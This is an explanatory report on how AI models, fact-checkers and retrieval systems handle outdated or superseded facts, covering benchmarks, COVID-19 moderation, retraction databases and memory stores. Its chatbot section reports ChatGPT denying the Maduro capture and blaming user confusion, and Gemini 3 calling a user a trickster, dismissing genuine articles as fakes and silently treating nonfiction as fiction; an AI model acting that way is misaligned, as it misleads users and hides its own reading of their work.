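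The low scores in the first column don't prove that models ignore dates. Even a careful person given only a 1984 document and a question dated March 2025 couldn't tell whether the rule still applied. A correct answer depends on recalling when the rule changed, which models do poorly. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 questions from real changes in medical guidelines. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate about earlier guidelines' recommendations as about current ones.

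Once the prompt contains an end date, a model only has to compare two dates. An experiment on the internal activity of the two large models supports this explanation. On up to 20 reversals per model, Ahmed and colleagues copied the activity at the question's date from one version of a prompt into the other. This moved the model's preference between the two answers about as much as changing the date itself did. Copying the activity at the document's date had almost no effect. The components involved also helped the models compare ordinary numbers.

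A program can also make the comparison before the model sees any text. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) did this for German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend*. Their program reads the date of the events from the question and searches only the legal provisions in force on that date. On 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome for 40% from memory, 47% with web search and 83% with the filtered statutes. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so some of the right outcomes were lucky guesses. The judge gave full marks for legal reasoning to none of the answers from memory, 3% of those with web search and just under half of those with the filter.

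### Current and outdated documents side by side

Ahmed and colleagues mostly supplied a single document in their tests, but a real search often finds several versions of the same fact. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied that situation with 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, which they built by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. One question is who holds the British royal post of Master of the Horse. The answer changed from Lord de Mauley in the June copy to Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy.

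The two copies of Wikipedia contained about 3.7 million changed pairs of sentences, and the filters kept about 134,000 (3.6%) as changes of fact. The true share is probably somewhat higher because the filters discarded edits that only added or only deleted text. Still, most edits clearly did not make the older sentence wrong, which fits the earlier warning about counting differences between two copies.

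Ouyang and colleagues then tested three models on 10,000 of the questions and allowed them to answer "Unsure". Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers, then the share of wrong ones, and the rest were "Unsure". Except in the first row, every prompt also included two passages on similar subjects that didn't contain the answer.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
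|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% / 29% | 4% / 15% | 1% / 2% |
| Current | 93% / 4% | 89% / 5% | 77% / 4% |
| Current and outdated | 81% / 15% | 69% / 19% | 54% / 20% |
| Outdated | 14% / 81% | 12% / 77% | 8% / 69% |

These models knew almost none of the answers beforehand, so the outdated passages did a different kind of harm than P measures. With no passage, Qwen2.5 7B said it was unsure 97% of the time and was wrong 2% of the time. With only an outdated passage, it was wrong 69% of the time.

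Including the current passage as well prevented most of these errors, but not all. Adding the outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers by 12 to 23 percentage points. The extra text alone doesn't explain the drop, because going from two off-topic passages to six changed Llama 3.1 70B's share of correct answers by less than one point.

Each prompt included the current date, the date when each passage was last modified, and an instruction to give an up-to-date answer. A model given two conflicting passages therefore only had to pick the newer one. Models didn't do this reliably, because the order of the passages made a large difference. The next table gives the share of correct answers when the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage. GPT-4o answered a sample of 1,000 questions.

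| Model | Newer passage first | Older passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 81% |

Putting the newer passage first helped both Llama models and hurt the other two, so no single order suits every model. The outdated passages were unusually similar to the current ones because they came from older versions of the same articles. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated material on the web is more varied, and it may be easier or harder for models to handle.

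### Ranking newer documents higher

A search program can try to keep outdated documents away from the model by favouring newer ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with an index that held one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their program scored each document as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document explicitly mentions replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise.

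Suppose the outdated document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, the current document has 0.7, and neither mentions replacing anything. An ordinary search would rank the outdated document first. If its recency is 0.6 and the current document's is 1, the outdated document scores 0.70 and the current one 0.85, so the current document ranks first. If someone has swapped the two dates by mistake, the outdated document ranks first, with 0.90 against 0.65.

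With correct dates, the new ranking reduced the share of correct answers overturned in all four comparisons, by 4.6 to 10.0 points:

| Field and model | Ordinary search | Newer documents ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

More than half of the correct answers still changed. One reason may be that the recency score depends on the range of years in the whole index. If the index covers 40 years, a document that is four years newer gains only 0.05 points, and a small difference in similarity can outweigh that gain.

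The benefit nearly disappeared when the documents had no dates. Three of the four comparisons then improved by 1 to 4 points and the fourth got slightly worse, but none of these changes was significant. With incorrect dates, the program never chose the current document in any field, which was worse than ordinary search.

Favouring new documents can also push useful ones out of the results, as it did in Karhade's artificial test. In the *HoH* search engine, an ordinary search put a current document among the first five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Giving older documents less weight reduced the outdated share to 50%, but also the current share to 70%. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns of the same loss of relevance and adds that a model told to favour recent statements can still choose the wrong value.

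Sometimes the older version of a law is the right one to apply. In an example from Prior and colleagues, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking an available judge. Police gained the power to do this only on 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful, but anyone who applied the newest version of the law would call it lawful. On 113 questions of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome for 35% from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% when searches were limited to the law in force at the time.

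### Answers that are only partly updated

In all of these tests, each fact has one old answer and one new one, but guidelines often change in smaller ways, such as by narrowing the group of patients who should receive a drug. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 such revisions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave each model the previous recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each response recognised the change, was clinically correct and fully included the new guidance.

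| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the study, but it still left out or distorted part of the change in more than a fifth of its responses. Outdated advice probably accounts for a minority of such failures. Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its responses, and its other common mistakes included leaving out an important condition and misstating the strength of a recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete updates.

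Outdated content persisted most often where a revision kept part of the old advice. Qwen3 4B retained some outdated content in 10.7% of cases where a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had added a new recommendation. A test with only two fixed answers could count an answer that mixed old and new advice as correct if its main recommendation matched the new guideline.

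## True claims rejected because they were new

Most of the correct claims that failed the Wikipedia check were probably old facts that Wikipedia had never covered. Individual incidents provide better evidence of checkers rejecting correct claims because they were too new. In 2020 and 2021, YouTube and Facebook tied their COVID-19 rules to the statements of health authorities, which sometimes lagged behind the evidence. In November 2025 and January 2026, chatbots denied facts newer than their training data.

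### What the WHO said about airborne spread

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" (WHO, 2020). In an accompanying graphic, it said that the virus travels in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which are "too heavy to hang in the air". The alternative view was that the virus also travels in aerosols, particles small enough to stay suspended and drift across a room.

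*Nature*'s timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads* shows how the WHO's position changed. The last column below gives the result of applying each statement to the claim "The virus can spread through the air in ordinary indoor spaces."

| Date | The WHO's position | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is "NOT airborne" | Contradicted |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" | Unsettled |
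| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread "can occur in specific settings", such as restaurants and offices | Supported |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended or travel more than a metre | Supported |
| 23 December 2021 | The same, now with the word "airborne" | Supported |

The virus spread the same way throughout, so the claim that it was airborne was as true in March 2020 as in December 2021. A checker that compared meanings would have accepted the claim after 206 days, but one that looked for the word "airborne" would have taken 635 days, until the WHO updated its page *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): How is it transmitted?* (2021).

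The WHO's statements also differed. *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a WHO scientific brief dated one day after the tweet, called droplets and contact the primary routes but allowed for airborne spread during certain medical procedures. A checker's verdict on "airborne" could therefore depend on whether it retrieved the tweet or the brief.

The brief's webpage now has a notice that a new version appeared on 9 July 2020, but the copy of the tweet held by the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic has none. Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022) describes the December 2021 change as a quiet update to a webpage. A developer who had stored the tweet would have had to compare it with later statements to find out it was outdated.

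May Chu, an epidemiologist quoted in CU Anschutz's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), says the WHO tends to be conservative because it wants to avoid publishing information that later proves incorrect. That is a good reason to write "we have no firm evidence of airborne spread", but it doesn't justify the tweet, which made a definite claim that proved incorrect.

### What YouTube removed

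In April 2020, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would violate the company's policy, the BBC's *Coronavirus* reported. The written policy followed in May. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2020), it banned COVID-19 content that posed "a serious risk of egregious harm" and named the WHO and local health authorities as the authoritative sources.

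In July 2020, Media Matters, a group that monitors the media, quoted YouTube's rule as prohibiting medical misinformation that contradicted the WHO "or" local health authorities. Read literally, the rule would bar any definite statement on a subject where the two disagreed, because the statement would contradict one of them. A YouTube spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the rule covered transmission, and that the company followed "evolving guidance" from the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

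From May until 9 July 2020, a video that correctly described airborne spread in restaurants therefore contradicted the WHO on a subject that YouTube's rule covered, but there seems to be no documented case of YouTube removing a video for this reason. The rule's condition about harm may explain why, since advice to open windows and avoid crowded rooms was unlikely to endanger anyone. Such removals may also have gone unreported.

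The removals that journalists did report are less clear-cut. In 2020, YouTube took down a video of Scott Atlas, a White House coronavirus adviser. In its notice, quoted by TheBlaze, YouTube said it removed the video for contradicting the WHO or local health authorities but didn't identify the offending statement, so the notice alone isn't enough to tell whether YouTube had removed a correct claim.

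In 2021, YouTube removed a video of a roundtable held on 18 March, at which Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and several scientists discussed lockdowns and masks for children. YouTube said the video contradicted the consensus of health authorities on masks. KFF Health News reported that the panel had made a factual mistake, so this is not a clear example of a correct video removed for being ahead of official guidance.

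YouTube penalised correct content for another reason. Techdirt's *Impossibility Of Content Moderation* (2021) describes a two-hour video in which a science educator known as Scientist Mel debunked anti-vaccine and anti-mask claims. YouTube gave her channel a strike for medical misinformation. Techdirt suggests that a hurried reviewer could easily have seen the false claims and missed the rebuttals. More recent WHO guidance would not have prevented this mistake, because Mel agreed with the guidance.

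The version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* archived in December 2024 warned that the policy might lag behind new guidance from health authorities or the WHO. Any such delay adds to the time an authority takes to accept new evidence. By July 2026, the warning no longer named the WHO but still mentioned the delay.

### Fact-checks that relied on the WHO

The WHO's position led fact-checkers to dispute the claim that the virus was airborne. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines made the claim in three speeches in April 2020. Vera Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, said that it needed context. It cited the WHO's brief, which limited possible airborne spread to procedures such as intubating a patient and reported no sign of it among more than 75,000 Chinese cases.

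"Needs context" is milder than "false", and Vera Files summarised the brief accurately. In Zimbabwe, CITE went further, quoting the WHO's tweet and writing that COVID-19 "has not been classified as airborne", though it warned that researchers were still establishing new facts. Its description of the WHO's classification was accurate, but a program that stored only the verdict would lose the warning.

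A single fact-check could affect thousands of posts on Facebook. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (2020), by Facebook vice president Guy Rosen, explained that after independent fact-checkers rated a post, software searched for copies of the same story and added warnings to them. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on around 4,000 articles, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. People who saw a warning went on to view the post only 5% of the time.

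Chua, writing in the Philippine newspaper *BusinessWorld*, lists Vera Files among Facebook's fact-checking partners. It is unclear whether Facebook used the Vera Files article about Duterte to label any posts.

### Facebook and the origin of the virus

Facebook also removed some claims. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, it added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to its list of falsehoods. Facebook could ban accounts that repeatedly shared claims on the list. On 26 May, Rosen announced that Facebook would no longer remove this claim, because of "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts.

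The claim was still unproven when Facebook made the change. The Cyprus Mail (2021) reported that week that US President Joe Biden had ordered his aides to look for answers and that intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories. Facebook was wrong to treat the claim as false, but the posts it removed can't count as correct claims wrongly rejected, because the origin of the virus is still disputed.

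Facebook's rule banned the claim that the virus was man-made, but a natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory. A post about such an escape did not necessarily make the banned claim, so a filter that treated all laboratory theories alike would have removed more than the rule required.

The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, examined Meta's full list of COVID-19 claims to remove after the company asked it for advice in July 2022. The Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* reports that the list then had about 80 claims and that Meta had changed its position on at least two, the virus's origin and its mortality rate. The public list had no change log, so users couldn't see when Meta had added, edited or dropped a claim.

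Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content under these rules and restored 1.3 million, or about 5%, on appeal. That percentage is a poor measure of how many correct claims Meta rejected, because it reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity, and some restored posts may have been jokes or personal stories, which the rules allowed. Appeals were also unlikely to reveal errors in Meta's list of false claims, since a reviewer who applied the list faithfully would uphold the removal of a true claim that was on it.

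### Why the platforms relied on health authorities

The platforms needed a way to judge medical claims quickly during an emergency, and leaving false ones online could cause serious harm. In research cited by the Oxford Internet Institute, 60% of people who believed that 5G networks caused COVID-19 symptoms said much of their knowledge about the virus came from YouTube.

Measures weaker than removal also had problems. Meta told the Oversight Board that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue. Its general information labels had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared misinformation. The Board concluded that removing the listed claims had been proportionate, given how dangerous and uncertain the disease was. Many people it consulted argued for erring on the side of saving lives.

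The Board's report also shows how an authority's cautious answer could become a definite verdict. Meta asked health authorities about claims it had identified on its platforms. In one exchange, it asked whether COVID-19 vaccines caused heart attacks. The authority replied that there was "no evidence" of this and warned that such fears could lead people to refuse vaccination. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination.

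"No evidence" can mean researchers have looked carefully and found nothing, or have hardly looked. A removal list doesn't distinguish between the two. The reply also shows why exact wording matters, since a filter would have to block posts about heart attacks without blocking accurate posts about myocarditis. Meta used automated classifiers in 19 languages for this work. Its rules did permit questions and expressions of uncertainty, so people had some room to discuss a possibility before an authority accepted it.

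The case for relying on authorities weakens if nobody revisits their answers. When Meta sought the Oversight Board's advice, more than two years into the pandemic, it had not asked the health authorities to reassess the claims. The Board recommended regular reviews and advised Meta to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence available when the company last reviewed the policy.

In a September 2025 letter to a congressional committee, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, lawyers for YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, called its earlier reliance on health authorities "well-intentioned" but wrote that it should never come "at the expense of public debate". The same day, the company said that creators banned under the old rules could return, CBS News reported in *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*.

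The letter is weak evidence about the accuracy of the removals, since Alphabet wrote it in response to subpoenas during a political dispute. Alphabet also wrote that the Biden administration had pressed the company about certain content. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that this "belated confession" could not be reconciled with testimony from 20 Alphabet employees. Neither side's argument about political pressure establishes whether YouTube removed correct medical claims.

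### Four chatbots and the capture of Maduro

Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern Time, the magazine *WIRED* asked four AI services why the US had done so. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, and added Perplexity, which advertises "real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes *WIRED*'s report at length.

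ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, it then suggested reasons a user might have become confused, including sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got the news wrong. Claude initially doubted the capture had happened, then searched the web and corrected itself. Gemini answered correctly.

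The news was already online. An Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026), republished by *Fortune*, is timestamped 8:35 am. Claude's first reaction and ChatGPT's answer both relied on training data that could not include the attack. Claude corrected itself after searching, but Perplexity's failure shows that a product built around search can still miss a major event.

A model trained before 2026 would have learned that Maduro was Venezuela's president. That fact alone doesn't contradict a report of his capture, because any president can lose power. Denying the report also requires the closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the model's information is false, which can't hold for events after training. A better answer from memory would have been that the model had no record of the capture and its information ended on a certain date.

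*WIRED* asked one question on one morning, so its test can't give an error rate. A later comparison suggests that the problem eased as coverage grew. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about the capture, and reported in an article updated on 5 January that most answered accurately.

A web search could have corrected ChatGPT about Maduro within minutes, because the correct answer was in the news. A search would have been much less useful to someone asking in March 2020 whether COVID-19 was airborne. The correct answer was still a minority view in the medical literature, and a search that favoured authoritative sources would have found the WHO's denial.

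### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A checker that relies on memory can also reject evidence that would correct it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy encountered this in November 2025, when he tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it initially had no internet connection. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it.

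Karpathy showed Gemini 3 real articles and images from 2025, and the model dismissed them as AI-generated fakes. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it accepted the date and apologised only once it could use Google Search. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

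Similar behaviour appeared in ordinary use. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an essay by a newsletter writer, describes asking Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The model then edited the text for flow and clarity. A user who read only the edited text might not have noticed that the model had treated the news as fiction.

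Probability theory offers one way to understand why more evidence did not help. Bayes' rule for updating a belief can be written as:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the year is 2025, or odds of 1 to 99. The next table uses invented ratios and treats the articles as independent.

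| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that it is 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| Three articles, each five times as likely if the year is 2025 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 56% |
| Three articles that a trickster could supply just as easily | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1% |
| A search result that is very hard for the user to fake | 1,000 | 91% |

If a model assumes that a user can fake anything, each article the user provides has a ratio of 1, and a hundred articles would be no more convincing than one. Search results are different because they don't come from the user. This calculation fits the reported behaviour, but it doesn't show how Gemini 3 produced its answers.

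It also suggests that the starting assumption was the greater mistake. People almost always use a model months or years after its training data ends, so it should assume a later date by default. A model that started with a 90% probability that the year was 2025 or later would not have needed to rely on Karpathy's articles.

### When disbelief is the right response

Users do give chatbots false information and fabricated evidence, and a system that accepted every surprising claim would be easy to mislead. The capture of Maduro shows how hard it can be to tell true claims from false ones, because fake images of the real event spread within hours. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checkers found a watermark from Google's AI tools in some of the photographs that supposedly showed armed guards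 escorting him across an airfield. At that point, the US government had confirmed the capture but had not released any official pictures of Maduro in custody.

Two days later, PolitiFact reported on more fakes. An X user admitted making one image of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro; the agents in authentic pictures were not wearing fatigues. Videos of people supposedly celebrating his capture contained inaccurate flags and objects that vanished.

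A checker had to accept the claim that US forces had captured Maduro while rejecting several pictures offered as proof. A chatbot that correctly identified the airfield photographs as fake would still have been wrong to conclude that the capture had not happened.

The fact-checkers also had better grounds for their verdict than Gemini 3, because they detected a watermark and checked the pictures against other information. Gemini 3 called real articles fake mainly because their dates conflicted with its training data. A model that treats every article dated after its training as a forgery will catch some forgeries, but will also reject every genuine report of recent news.

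### Looking up a claim and checking its derivation

A checker can assess some claims by examining the argument itself, without knowing whether anyone has accepted the conclusion. Suppose a fact-checker has a snapshot from October 2026, and a user submits the claim "The Riemann hypothesis has been proved." The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on a single line. In the snapshot, it is an open problem, so the checker marks the claim as contradicted.

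That verdict would have been correct in October, and a sensible default, since people announce proofs every year and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The claim became true on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the AI model Claude.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Each step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. A proof that the square of every even number is even shows how this works:

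1. If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, by the definition of "even".
2. Therefore n² = (2k)² = 4k².
3. This equals 2 × (2k²), which is twice a whole number.
4. Therefore n² is even, again by definition.

Lean's core program, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. It accepts the proof if every step follows and rejects it if a step is missing, whether the theorem is new to mathematicians or listed as true in every textbook.

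Lean does use stored knowledge, such as Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics on which Alpöge's proof builds. But Mathlib's theorems come with proofs that the kernel can recheck, so their authority doesn't depend on who added them or when. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of all 175,187 files in Alpöge's release. A second, independently written kernel also checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. Neither check found an error, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

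A valid proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, so mathematicians could examine it before anyone had a proof. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Human experts had to judge whether that statement captures what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and they had vetted it carefully.

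The communities also considered whether the software could be wrong or the code could interfere with it. They exported the proof to a file that couldn't run code and gave it to several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The communities certified the result on 21 November, the day after its release.

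However, Lean needs a proof to check, and the imaginary fact-checker received only a sentence. To reach the right verdict, the fact-checker would still need new information, either Alpöge's files or a reliable report about them. If Lean finds a gap in a proof, that proof has failed, but the theorem may still be true. To show that the theorem is false, someone would need to prove the opposite.

Few everyday claims come with a proof that a computer can check completely. Apart from mathematics, the main examples are claims about how software behaves. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a model of the software, then run tests to see whether the production code behaves the same way. The proof covers only the model, so confidence in the production code also depends on the tests.

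A program can also check the calculations in a scientific paper, as researchers did when they recalculated meta-analyses without the retracted trials. Such a check would catch an arithmetic error, but it could miss invented patient data if the numbers were consistent. Claims about the spread of a virus or the capture of a president also depend on observations. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from the reported observations, but it needs other evidence to tell whether those observations are genuine.

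## How systems detect that a stored fact has expired

Few stored facts come with a proof that a program can recheck, so a store needs some other sign that one of them has expired. Developers use four:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An outside notice, such as a retraction | A withdrawal that somebody announced | Findings that later work replaced without any notice |
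| A newer version arriving in the store | A changed value, if the program recognises that both statements concern the same fact | Changes that nobody entered |
| The end of a review period | An entry old enough to need checking | Whether the fact has changed |
| A statistical warning | An entry that resembles others that later failed | Most individual failures |

### How a retraction notice reaches a store

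Many tools that warn about retractions depend on Retraction Watch's database, which Crossref distributes. Crossref describes most of the route that a notice takes:

1. A journal publishes the notice, and the publisher should also register it with Crossref.
2. Retraction Watch looks for notices in PubMed, on publishers' websites and elsewhere, and checks each one by hand.
3. Crossref releases the data as a file, updated on working days, and since January 2025 also through an interface that other programs can query.
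4. A database or reference manager compares the list with its own papers, usually by DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) or PubMed number.

Searching for retractions by hand matters because publishers leave many of them unregistered. When Crossref (2023) announced that it had acquired the Retraction Watch database, publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions, while the database listed about 43,000.

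Reference managers can alert authors to retractions when they cite papers. According to Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration*, the program warns users who try to cite a retracted paper. If a paper already cited in a document is retracted later, Zotero warns the user the next time the citations are updated. Zotero matches papers to the Retraction Watch database by DOI or PubMed number, which only about three quarters of the entries had when the feature began. EndNote added alerts from the same database in November 2021, according to infoDOCKET's *EndNote Adds Retraction Watch Notification Integration* (2021).

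Databases usually flag older retractions, but recent ones can take months to appear. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, OpenAlex labelled as retracted 392 of 397 sampled papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a Zotero user described a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref's records on 1 December 2025. Zotero still showed no warning after the Retraction Watch file was updated on 30 March 2026.

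Some of the delay is deliberate, because Crossref's file leaves out new entries until someone has fully reviewed them, to avoid spreading errors. In January 2026, a user named wanghongtao reported another missing warning in *Retraction watch dont work in Zotero 8 beta*. A Zotero developer asked Retraction Watch and Crossref about it and learned that new entries can appear on Retraction Watch's search page before this review is complete.

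Retraction data can still contain errors. *Correcting a Retractiona Watch error* (2026) describes a sound 2013 paper that a journal accidentally republished in 2016. The journal retracted the duplicate, but the Retraction Watch file listed the original's DOI, so Zotero marked the sound paper as retracted. A fact-checker using that file would have wrongly rejected the paper's findings.

*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* shows how much the Retraction Watch and PubMed lists of retracted papers differ. Its copy of the Retraction Watch data, from 30 October 2026, lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed labelled as retracted, and three quarters of these had notices from 2024 or later. The PubMed data was older, from that year's annual release, so the missing papers were not simply the newest retractions. PubMed labelled as retracted 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that had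 a PubMed number. Some of the remaining 11% were probably retracted after the PubMed release. Reactome's scripts check both lists, so they would miss fewer retractions.

Other indexes also differ on which publications are retracted. *Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2024) cites an April 2023 comparison of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. The comparison found 49,924 publications listed as retracted in at least one of the four sources, and the sources were inconsistent on more than a fifth of them.

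Common rules could close some of these gaps. In 2024, the standards organisation NISO recommended that publishers add "RETRACTED:" to a retracted paper's title, watermark the PDF and notify the databases that received the paper. It also recommended that publishers, where feasible, tell the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. NISO prefers automatic updates and otherwise asks for updates "in a timely manner" or on a schedule agreed with the recipient.

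Notices don't help with superseded findings such as SIRT5's old function. For these, a program has to detect that a newer statement has replaced an older one.

### When the old and new versions are both in the store

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has stored "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user then asks which team the cyclist rides for now. A similarity search ranks stored statements by how closely they match the question. It has no basis for ranking one of these above the other, because both name Sagan and the question doesn't name a team.

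To measure how often similarity search returns outdated facts, Murshed took 892 facts from Wikidata that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's employers, football clubs' coaches and countries' heads of government. A program added the statements to a store in chronological order and then queried it for each current value. On the 468 facts kept for the final test, similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the questions and the current one first for 46%.

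Simply putting the newer of the program's two closest matches first raised the share of correct first results to 92.5%. This worked for 97% of the facts with two versions but only 53% of the 45 facts with three or more, because their current version was often not among the two closest matches.

Sorting also leaves the old statement in the results. For 97% of the questions, the first five results still included both a current and an outdated version. Murshed gave these results to two language models and compared their answers with those from a store that overwrites a statement when a newer one about the same fact arrives:

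| Correct answers | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates shown | GLM-4.6, no dates shown | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Closest two sorted by date | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Old statements overwritten | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Sorting the search results doubled how often the first one was correct but made Qwen's answers much worse. When Murshed reversed the order of the same results, sorting improved Qwen's answers, which suggests that Qwen was choosing results by position. A developer who checked only whether the first result was correct would have missed the decline in Qwen's answers.

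Showing the year beside each statement removed most of the errors without changing the store. Models in the *HoH* tests were also given dates but still made many mistakes, perhaps because they had to find the answer in Wikipedia passages, whereas Murshed's statements were single sentences. Dates are an easy fix for simple facts, but only if the store includes them.

### Recognising that two statements concern one fact

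Overwriting put the current statement first for 97% of the questions, left no contradictions in the results, and cut the store from 995 statements to 467. But the program matched statements by looking for the subject's full name, which every statement in this version of the test included.

People usually give a full name once and then shorten it, so Murshed reran the test with shortened names in the later statements where possible, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The questions still used full names.

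| Correct first result | Full names repeated | Short names after the first mention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46% | 11% |
| Closest two sorted by date | 93% | 74% |
| Overwriting, exact name match | 97% | 17% |
| Overwriting, approximate name match | 97% | 71% |
| Overwriting, perfect matching | 98% | 83% |

With exact matching, the program treated "Ebrard" as a new person and left the old statement about Marcelo Ebrard in place. It split the versions of 89% of the facts across several entries. A question with the full name then usually retrieved the oldest statement, because that statement contained the full name.

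Recognition isn't the only difficulty, since even perfect matching fell to 83%. The store then held one correct entry per fact, but similarity search sometimes missed entries that contained only a short name. Using the approximate matcher on the question as well raised its result from 71% to 83%, but its list of known names contained exactly the 468 subjects that the questions asked about. When Murshed enlarged the list to 2,995 names, approximate matching during storage went from 11 points behind perfect matching to 29 points behind.

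A looser rule for matching names finds more old statements but also makes more false matches. If the store contains two people called Harris, a new job for one may overwrite the other's job, and the lost fact can't be recovered. A program also has to recognise that "serves as" and "now occupies the office of" describe the same relation, and that a second job doesn't always replace the first. Murshed's main test avoided that last problem by using only facts with a single value in each year.

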